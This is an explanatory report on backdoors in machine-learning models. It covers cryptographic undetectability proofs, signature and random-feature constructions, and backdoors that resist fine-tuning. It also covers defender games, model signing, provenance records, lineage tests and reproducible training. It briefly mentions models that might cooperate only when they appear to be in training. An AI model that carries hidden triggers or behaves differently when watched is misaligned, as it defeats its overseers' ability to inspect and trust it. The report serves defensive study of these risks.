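The proofs that some backdoors escape every efficient test mostly rely on cryptographers' belief that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. The strongest of these proofs don't cover language models as developers train them today. Other theorems show that the defender can succeed in some cases.

### What "undetectable" means

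Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company returns a backdoored model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by adjusting a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The attacker can therefore control the model's answer to any input, rather than only setting off one fixed behavior with a planted phrase or file path.

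The bank wants to know whether it received an honest model. Let A be any test that takes a model and outputs 1 if it classes the model as backdoored. The test's advantage is

| Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1] |.

A scanner that flags 95 percent of backdoored models and 1 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.94, while one that flags 30 percent of both has an advantage of zero.

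The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, such as n³. A negligible advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n. A tester with unlimited time might still find a difference between the models.

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for two kinds of tester. A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A white-box tester also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from a white-box tester is harder because that tester can also run every black-box test.

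### Hiding a backdoor from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from a black-box tester. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model contains this check. It answers normally unless part of the input is a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants.

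A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model. In a simplified version of the backdoor that uses an n-bit checksum instead of a signature, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of activating the backdoor. With n = 128, a tester who sent a billion queries a second for a billion years would have at most about a one in 10 trillion chance of activating it.

This method works on any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, so blocking every known example would not block the next. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so such a tester might notice it but still could not trigger the backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the idea to image classifiers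 and reported that processing the signatures took a lot of extra computation.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning need not remove a backdoor. An attacker can rewrite any neural network, at roughly the same size and with one more layer, so that it gives the same answers but its gradient is exactly zero on any new training data. Gradient descent then never changes its weights. A company that fine-tuned such a network would soon notice that it wasn't learning anything, so a real attacker would want to protect only the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this protection. These results are about specially built networks and don't predict how long a backdoor would last in an ordinary language model.

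### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

The white-box results in the 2022 paper apply to a much narrower group of models. In random-feature learning, the trainer fills the network's first layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output layer. With random Fourier features, the classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ, and the gᵢ are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, which looks normal but contains a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the classifier's answer.

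Telling the two distributions apart amounts to solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normally distributed numbers, and must decide whether the z values are random numbers between 0 and 1 or the fractional parts of γ(y · s) + e. Here s is the secret direction, γ is a fixed scale and e is a small random error. Earlier work showed that this is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit. It relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means detecting slightly increased variation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

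The Fourier-feature backdoor has two weaknesses. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy the attack. The key also gives its owner less power than the theorem might suggest. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause a wrong answer) stronger than those the key provides.

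### Who chooses the random numbers

In the random-feature backdoors, the trainer runs the algorithm the customer requested on the data the customer specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector who checked the data and code would find nothing wrong. If the doctored numbers were the stated starting point, the correspondence claim could therefore be true even though the benignity claim was false.

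Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who sees the random numbers used in training, so publishing them afterward would not expose it. Instead, the trainer must not be free to choose the numbers. The customer could supply them, the trainer could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server was honest. The numbers would then not contain the trainer's secret direction, so this particular attack would fail.

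The customer would still need proof that the trainer had used those numbers and followed the algorithm. Producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Public randomness also does not prevent data poisoning or later edits to the weights. It helps less when the trainer also chooses the data and the method, as the developer of a base model does.

It is less clear how much the random starting weights matter in a language model, because the developer then trains all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor in those weights could survive that much training.

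### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the remaining layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor key lets the trainer change an input substantially while barely changing the output. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original picture than to its output for a picture of another ankle boot.

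Here even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably identify the backdoored network. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test has an advantage above √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this limit is 0.1, so a tester who is equally likely to receive either kind of network would judge correctly at most 55 percent of the time.

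Unlimited computing power doesn't help detect the backdoor, because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find such pairs efficiently without a key. A dishonest trainer builds the first layer around a key, so the main difference from an honest network is that the trainer knows the key, and no scan of the weights can reveal that knowledge.

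Two other studies deal with more typical, modern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides backdoors in already trained models, with a proof based on sparse PCA. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) as experiments in which the backdoor withstood several defenses.

The strongest result for language models comes from Kalavasis and colleagues, who used indistinguishability obfuscation in 2024. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started as. It can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes it as still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the honest models in the proof must also contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary language models do not contain.

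Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built transformers (the design behind most language models) with backdoors that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, these backdoors fall short of full white-box undetectability, so a tester might still find signs that a model had been modified.

### A game between attacker and defender

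Because some backdoors are undetectable in this sense, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Their defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger, as a run-time monitor would. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from some class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
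2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender needs the trigger x* to be random and unknown to the attacker when the attacker chooses f. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the f that answers 1 on x*, then an f* that answers 1 on a different, random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on one input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

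With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant times dε.

The defender tries to predict the original function's output on a suspicious input. It labels random inputs with the suspect function's outputs, learns from them, and predicts the output for the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's output.

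Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. If each round uses 200,000 random inputs, the chance that the backdoor affects any of them is at most 20 percent. A good enough learner then mispredicts a new answer at most 0.5 percent of the time, and with enough rounds the defender wins about 98.5 percent of games. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch this way, because a function from a simple class has to be very unusual to differ at so few points.

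This guarantee is of little use for a large neural network. If the network's VC dimension were 7 billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one in 7 billion inputs for the guarantee to apply. The learner in the proof also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered defenders limited to polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the same voting method defends that class efficiently. Defense can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees, which check one bit of the input after another until they reach an answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given endpoint k checks deep with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually lies at the end of a long path, so the defender only has to count the checks each input takes. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random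 input in a million takes 30 or more checks, so flagging those inputs would cause few false alarms.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, any efficient defender will fail to do noticeably better than guessing on some polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can compute such circuits, so no efficient monitor can protect every possible network. But the attacker in this proof obfuscates the original function as well as the backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues also note that a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily recognize the trigger. Information about how a model was made can therefore, at least in principle, allow a defense that is impossible from the weights alone.

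The defender's guarantees assume a randomly drawn trigger, so they don't carry over directly to real attacks, in which an attacker can choose a convenient trigger such as a date or a common kind of file path. They also don't cover hidden behaviors that nobody planted. Christiano and colleagues were partly interested in models that might learn to cooperate only when they seem to be in training. In that case the trigger would depend on the model and its training data.

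### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that do this using only queries to the model. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, a property of tasks in which the answer to one question can be calculated from the answers to randomly chosen ones.

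For example, suppose the correct output for x is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101, and a backdoored model outputs 50 instead of 21 when x = 7. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and queries the model on 47 (7 + 40) and on 40. The outputs are 40 and 19, and their difference is 21, the correct output for 7. Each query on its own is a random number, so the attacker can't arrange for it to trigger the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, this calculation fails at most 2 percent of the time, and a majority vote over several random numbers makes failure less likely.

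Christiano and colleagues list the classes of function that these methods cover. When the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can correct the model's answers one at a time. For "Fourier-heavy" functions, which consist of a limited number of strong periodic components, the defender can build an entire clean model. The attacker controls the model but not the correct answers, so it can't remove this structure. Nobody knows of a similar structure in a coding agent's work. A user can't replace one programming request with several random ones and calculate the right command from the replies.

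The 2022 paper describes another way to neutralize backdoors by averaging the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the change has little effect. The method assumes that the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can also make a larger change.

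### Whether any scanner can work

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." This is true of the backdoors they construct, and it rules out an efficient scanner that can tell, for any model, whether it is clean. Scanners may still find the backdoors people actually plant, because the signature theorem doesn't restrict scanners that read the weights, and the random-feature theorems cover a kind of network that few developers use for language.

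An attacker who can only poison training data may not be able to plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through examples labeled by whether they contain the trigger. If training on these examples produces a model that recognizes the trigger in new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule that defines the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as well, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. If the attacker's model misses 5 percent of triggers, the defender's copy should miss about 5 percent too.

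Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key was random enough to make learning the rule a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

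The defender in this theorem already has examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model normally lacks. The theorem also covers only reconstructing a trigger's rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus technique, or who tamper with the randomness of training. The poisoning it describes is also simpler than poisoning in a web crawl, where planted pages are mixed with billions of others. The theorem removes one reason to think scanning for poisoned models is hopeless, but only experiments can show how well a particular scanner works.

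### Whether the assumptions still hold

In 2026, AI models overturned several long-standing conjectures about which problems are hard for computers. The undetectability theorems depend on conjectures of this kind, though they don't all depend on the same ones.

| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Queries only | Any | One-way functions exist |
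| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Weights and training data | One hidden layer, with a random first layer | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Weights and training data | One hidden layer, with a random first layer | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Deep networks (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Weights | Networks with a fixed random first layer and two other constraints | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for the key's advantage |
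| Undefendable circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | The full function and a suspicious input | Polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of short logical conditions can all be true at once, takes exponential time. None of the theorems in the table assumes the hypothesis. They require problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is far slower than polynomial. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, that lowers the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 270,000.

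The algorithm also has no practical effect on problems of realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best proven bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

A fast algorithm for lattice problems would be much more damaging. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), a reposting of a 2005 paper by Oded Regev, states the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within any polynomial factor. The random-feature backdoor relies on a version of this conjecture that also rules out such algorithms on quantum computers.

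In August 2026, Daniel Simon published what he believed was a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm itself could not work, so fixing Simon's analysis would not help. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) noted that, according to their computer-checked proof, the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is exponential, at least 2^(n/9).

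Individual cryptographic schemes are easier to attack than the general assumptions behind them. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that breaking one algorithm is much easier than showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable. In July 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered method for recovering keys in HAWK, a signature scheme, along with an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses both in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Aaronson wrote in October that AI companies had begun testing whether their latest models could break important cryptographic protocols, so more such attacks would not be surprising.

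The signature backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme, so an attacker who learned that one scheme was broken could use another in the next model. Models already released would still use the broken scheme. If cryptographers found a practical way to recover that scheme's signing key from the public key, anyone who had located the signature check in a model's weights could produce a working trigger. A defender could then prove that the backdoor existed, but other attackers could use it too.

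## Signed records of where a model came from

Fine-tuning and scanning can't establish that a model has no hidden behavior, so a buyer may also want to know who made it and how. Software engineers have long kept such records in a form that nobody can alter without detection, and several companies now do the same for models. These records are strong evidence for the integrity claim, but for the correspondence claim they are only as reliable as the person or system that signed them.

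### Following one model

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an open-weight base model on programming examples and sells the result to a bank. The firm first computes a digest, or cryptographic fingerprint, of every file it uses. The hash function SHA-256, for example, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

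A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification for signing them together, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The publisher lists every file's digest in a manifest and signs the manifest (OpenSSF, 2025). The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. If an attacker replaced only the tokenizer, the signature check would fail.

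Signing a model takes little time. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) hashed and signed a 48-gigabyte model in about two seconds on a large server. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

To sign, the firm could keep a long-lived secret key, but then it has to guard the key and replace it if somebody steals it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this:

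1. An engineer at the firm logs in through a provider such as Microsoft or Google, which confirms the engineer's identity.
2. The engineer's computer makes a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity, typically for ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the manifest's digest with the private key and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
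4. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry, and the firm publishes this proof with the model. Nobody needs the private key again.

Rekor's operators can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed, because the log is a Merkle tree. Take four entries with digests h₁ to h₄. Rekor hashes them in pairs to get H(h₁, h₂) and H(h₃, h₄), then hashes those two results to get the root. Changing an old entry would change the root, which other people have already saved. To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and anyone can use these with the entry's own digest to recompute the root. A proof for a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 digests.

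So far the firm has signed only the finished model. To record how it made the model, it also needs an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the inputs and the output by their digests. Many software projects use the in-toto format for attestations. The digests in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Item | Digest | Who signs | What the bank checks |
|---|---|---|---|
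| Base model | b41f | The base's developer | The developer's identity, and that the attestation lists b41f |
| Dataset | 07ce | Whoever compiled it | The compiler's identity, and that the attestation lists 07ce |
| Training code and settings | 9d20 | The firm | That 9d20 is the version the firm describes |
| Attestation for the training run | b41f, 07ce and 9d20 in, e6a8 out | The firm, or the machine that ran the training | The signer's identity |
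| Fine-tuned model | e6a8 | The firm | That the downloaded files match e6a8 |

If the firm had mistakenly started from a doctored re-upload of the base model, the attestation would list a digest other than b41f, and the bank could see the mismatch.

The bank also has to know whose signature to expect. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model supplies the signer's claimed identity and login provider. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* also describes matching the signature to a known, trusted identity. Without this step, an attacker could sign a doctored model with their own account, under a name resembling a famous company's, and the signature would still be valid.

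Stolen accounts are a harder problem. In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that model hubs could let publishers sign with their hub accounts, which would make signing almost effortless. But a thief who took over an account might be able to sign as its owner, and the owner would find out only by checking the log.

### Schemes and their adoption

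NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. By July 2025, Google's hub Kaggle had also integrated OMS, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Hugging Face, which is much larger, has long offered an older way to sign uploads, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2 percent of its models used it.

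Other software repositories had similar trouble. The Python Package Index dropped its optional signatures because few developers used them and many of the existing ones could not be verified. Packages on Maven Central, a repository for Java, have signatures because the repository requires them. Signing may stay rare on model hubs until they require it or do it automatically.

A framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the records of how software was built. At build level 1, the producer supplies a record. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it, and at level 3, the service also isolates each build so that the producer can't easily forge the record. Some developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning. The levels measure how hard a record is to falsify, so a model trained on poisoned data could still reach level 3.

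A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have versions for AI models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends recording each dataset's version, origin, checksum, token counts and processing steps. It also recommends recording the proportions in which the developer mixed the datasets, because these affect the model's behavior.

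Many developers treat their training data as a trade secret and won't publish such a list. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers instead publish a single digest computed from the whole dataset. A developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the dataset without revealing the rest. Computing the digest for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. If researchers identified a poisoned web page, developers could show whether their dataset contained it. However, the proof covers only exact copies of the page, and it doesn't show that the developer trained on the data behind the published digest.

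*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes a gate that uses all these records to decide which models may enter a company's systems. The gate checks signatures and in-toto attestations, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a model arrives without a signer's identity and in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing.

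The gate can't require attestations for every model, because most models don't have them. When they are missing, it relies on safe loading, scanning and quarantine. Tan and colleagues describe a design and a plan for testing it but report no results. They acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors. A backdoored model with complete and accurate records would probably get through.

### Records signed by hardware

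If the firm signs its own attestation, the bank has only the firm's word for how it trained the model. The firm could train on one dataset and list another. Somebody could rerun the training to check, or the machine that did the training could sign the record.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including software that the machine's operator controls. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the resulting digest, called a measurement, with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The bank can check this signature and compare the measurement with the digest of the training software it expected.

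*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system of this kind that researchers at Intel built on the company's TDX technology. The system hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage of training and signs the record with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record also contains the digests of the attestations for the inputs it used. The bank can therefore trace the finished model back through fine-tuning to data preparation, and notice if somebody skipped or reordered a stage. A modified version of Rekor stores the records.

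Atlas added less than 8 percent overhead to training when its developers fine-tuned BERT and a model that ranks search results. Both models are small, whereas large language models need many GPUs working together. Spoczynski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attestation support for GPUs and other accelerators was still a problem, although Atlas protected data moving between the processor and the GPU.

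The bank has to trust that the chip isolates memory correctly, and that the manufacturer has kept its own keys secret and never vouched for a fake chip. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing or power use. These exclusions matter a great deal if the firm owns the machine, because the bank is trying to check the firm, which would have unlimited physical access to the hardware. A cloud company with no stake in the model would be a safer host.

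Trusted hardware could also prevent the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues that relies on doctored random numbers, because attested software could draw the random seed inside the protected area. Recording a hash of the seed, as Tan and colleagues propose, isn't enough. The bank would still need someone to read the attested software, because a measurement identifies a program without showing what it does.

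### Testing ancestry without records

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60 percent of the site's models named no parent. When a model names no parent, researchers can sometimes use statistical tests on weights or outputs to infer whether it is related to another model. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, these tests could locate its undeclared descendants. They could also identify the base model that a defender needs for the weight comparisons that Khilar and others use to find triggers.

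Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what the network does, so similar units need not be in the same positions in two models that started from different random weights. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and check whether the paired units are in the same positions.

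With five units in a layer, two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance one time in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, so a chance match is practically impossible. The test identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

Shuffling the units after fine-tuning defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues made a more robust version that compares two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together. It still identified a descendant of Llama 2 when they replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks (the parts with the hidden units) with one trained from scratch. This version lacks the mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

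Other tests also use the weights. The modelDNA tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) subtract the structure that training tends to produce in any model and compare what remains. All these tests classify a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, even if the student has inherited one of the teacher's hidden behaviors.

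A buyer who can only query a model has to compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gives the parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 on which the parent reliably picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks. Related models tend to make the same mistakes. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave its parent's wrong answer on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 10.

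None of these methods is designed to show which of two related models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the order from how well each model predicts certain texts. For a set P of examples from one fine-tuning task, they compute

δ(f → m) = average over P of [ S_m − S_f ],

where S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a legal model has a score of −1.5 on medical examples, and a version of it fine-tuned on medicine has a score of −1.1. The difference is +0.4 from the legal model to the medical one and −0.4 the other way. On legal examples the two should differ little, because the medical model inherited that training. This pattern suggests that the legal model is the parent. The method needs a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks, and works best with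 the actual training examples.

| Test | What it needs | Relatives found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, basic version | Both models' weights | 69 of 69 pairs | Set by the user's threshold |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | 13 of 13 parents | 0 of 107 pairs |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights | Perfect separation on small benchmarks | None on the same benchmarks |
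| Zhang and colleagues | The parent's probabilities and the suspect's answers | 87.8% of 98 pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier output test | Both models' outputs | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities for chosen texts | Correct parent for 74% of models | Wrong parent for 26% |

The perfect scores come from small tests. Zero false alarms in 107 pairs is compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 2.8 percent, and identifying the correct parent in all 13 cases is compatible with a miss rate of about 21 percent. At a false alarm rate of even 1 percent, a tester who compared a model with 37 unrelated bases, the number in modelDNA's database, would have about a 31 percent chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors were independent.

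Results also depend on how the tester formats the prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that four earlier output tests, including *Model Provenance Testing*, detected only 7 to 19 percent of related pairs at the same false alarm rate. When every model received plain text instead of its usual chat format, the best of the four detected 81.6 percent, compared with Stemma's 89.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against anyone trying to evade it, and they advise against using it as the only evidence in a dispute.

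A lineage test is also a poor substitute for a digest. In one of modelDNA's trials, fine-tuning had changed a model's weights so little that the tool labeled the model a compressed copy of its parent. A Lazarus-style edit to a few neurons would change the weights much less, so the tool would probably identify the right parent but miss the edit. Comparing digests would reveal the change.

### Whether a signed model is a safe one

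Checking a signature can detect whether someone swapped the bank's file on the hub or during the download. If the training system signs the weights as soon as it produces them, the check can also detect later edits in storage. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage of training. If a company signs only at release, the signature can't be used to detect tampering at earlier stages.

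But a signature can't show what happened to a model before it was signed. Google, which helped write the OMS software, says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An insider can break that condition before the model is signed. ByteDance, for example, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training.

A signed record also cannot expose a backdoor in the signed data. If the base's developer had unknowingly trained on documents like those that Hu and colleagues planted, everyone in the chain could sign honestly and all of the bank's checks would succeed. The signatures are evidence for integrity and correspondence, but they don't show that the model is safe. The bank could even end up less safe if it tested the model less because the signatures were in order. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that such records could become a box-ticking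 exercise.

People who build signing systems mostly don't claim that signing prevents backdoors. They follow the example of Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that engineers created after attackers broke into DigiNotar in 2011, a company that vouched for the identity of websites. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate and hold the company that issued it responsible, but they don't stop the company from issuing it. Similarly, a firm that signed a backdoored model can't plausibly say later that somebody else altered the file. This gives a company with a reputation to lose reason to be careful about what it signs, but it deters an anonymous uploader with a disposable email account much less.

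Records also help after someone discovers a problem. If researchers showed in 2027 that dataset 07ce was poisoned, the bank could search its attestations for that digest and withdraw every affected model the same day. Without records, it would have to ask each supplier and rely on their memories. Google expects tamper-proof records to automate a significant part of this work. If the bank scanned a model again with a newer tool, it could also use the records to confirm that this was the same model it had been using.

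However, somebody has to find the backdoor first, and the signatures don't help with that. A recall also reaches only the descendants whose makers kept records. Tests on weights could find many of the others, but not models trained on a backdoored model's answers.

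## Retraining a model bit for bit, and proving how it was trained

A buyer who doesn't trust the signer of a training record could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. An exact match would be much stronger evidence for the correspondence claim than a signature. Until recently, this test wasn't feasible for language models, because repeating the same training almost never produces identical weights, even when everyone involved acts honestly. In 2026, researchers solved this problem in several ways, and others developed checks that require less computation than a full rerun.

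### Reproducible builds in software and in training

Software users have a similar problem. Developers may publish a program's source code, but most people download a file that a compiler produced from it. If an intruder controlled the computer that ran the compiler, the file could contain something that the source code doesn't. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent builders can then check the official download by comparing its fingerprint with those of their own files. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the Linux distributions Debian, Tails and NixOS have put substantial effort into making their software reproducible.

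Hatta's paper applies the same idea to AI models, whose weights depend on more inputs than a program does.

| In a software build | In training | A difference that would change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | Training data, in the order the model sees it | One extra document, which shifts all the text after it |
| Build script | Training code and settings | A slightly higher learning rate |
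| No close counterpart | Random seed and starting weights | A seed of 43 instead of 42 |
| Compiler and libraries | Training framework and GPU libraries | An update that adds numbers in a different order |
| Build machine | Type and number of GPUs | 24 GPUs instead of 48 |

Publishing everything in the middle column doesn't guarantee that a rerun gives the same bits. Hatta points out that this is true even of the most complete tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which includes the raw data, checkpoints and logs. A compiler mostly handles text and whole numbers, which any computer can process exactly, but training is mostly arithmetic with fractions, which computers round.

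### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The same effect lets an unmodified compiler activate a backdoor.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic. In that order, the sum is about 23.3828144. If the chip adds 0.2 before the second number, the sum is 23.3828125, about two millionths less. When the program stores the two sums with 16 bits, they round in different directions, to 23.390625 and 23.375, which are about 8,000 times as far apart.

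A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads that run in parallel, and a different type of GPU splits it differently, which can slightly change the result. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so these small differences can grow over thousands of steps.

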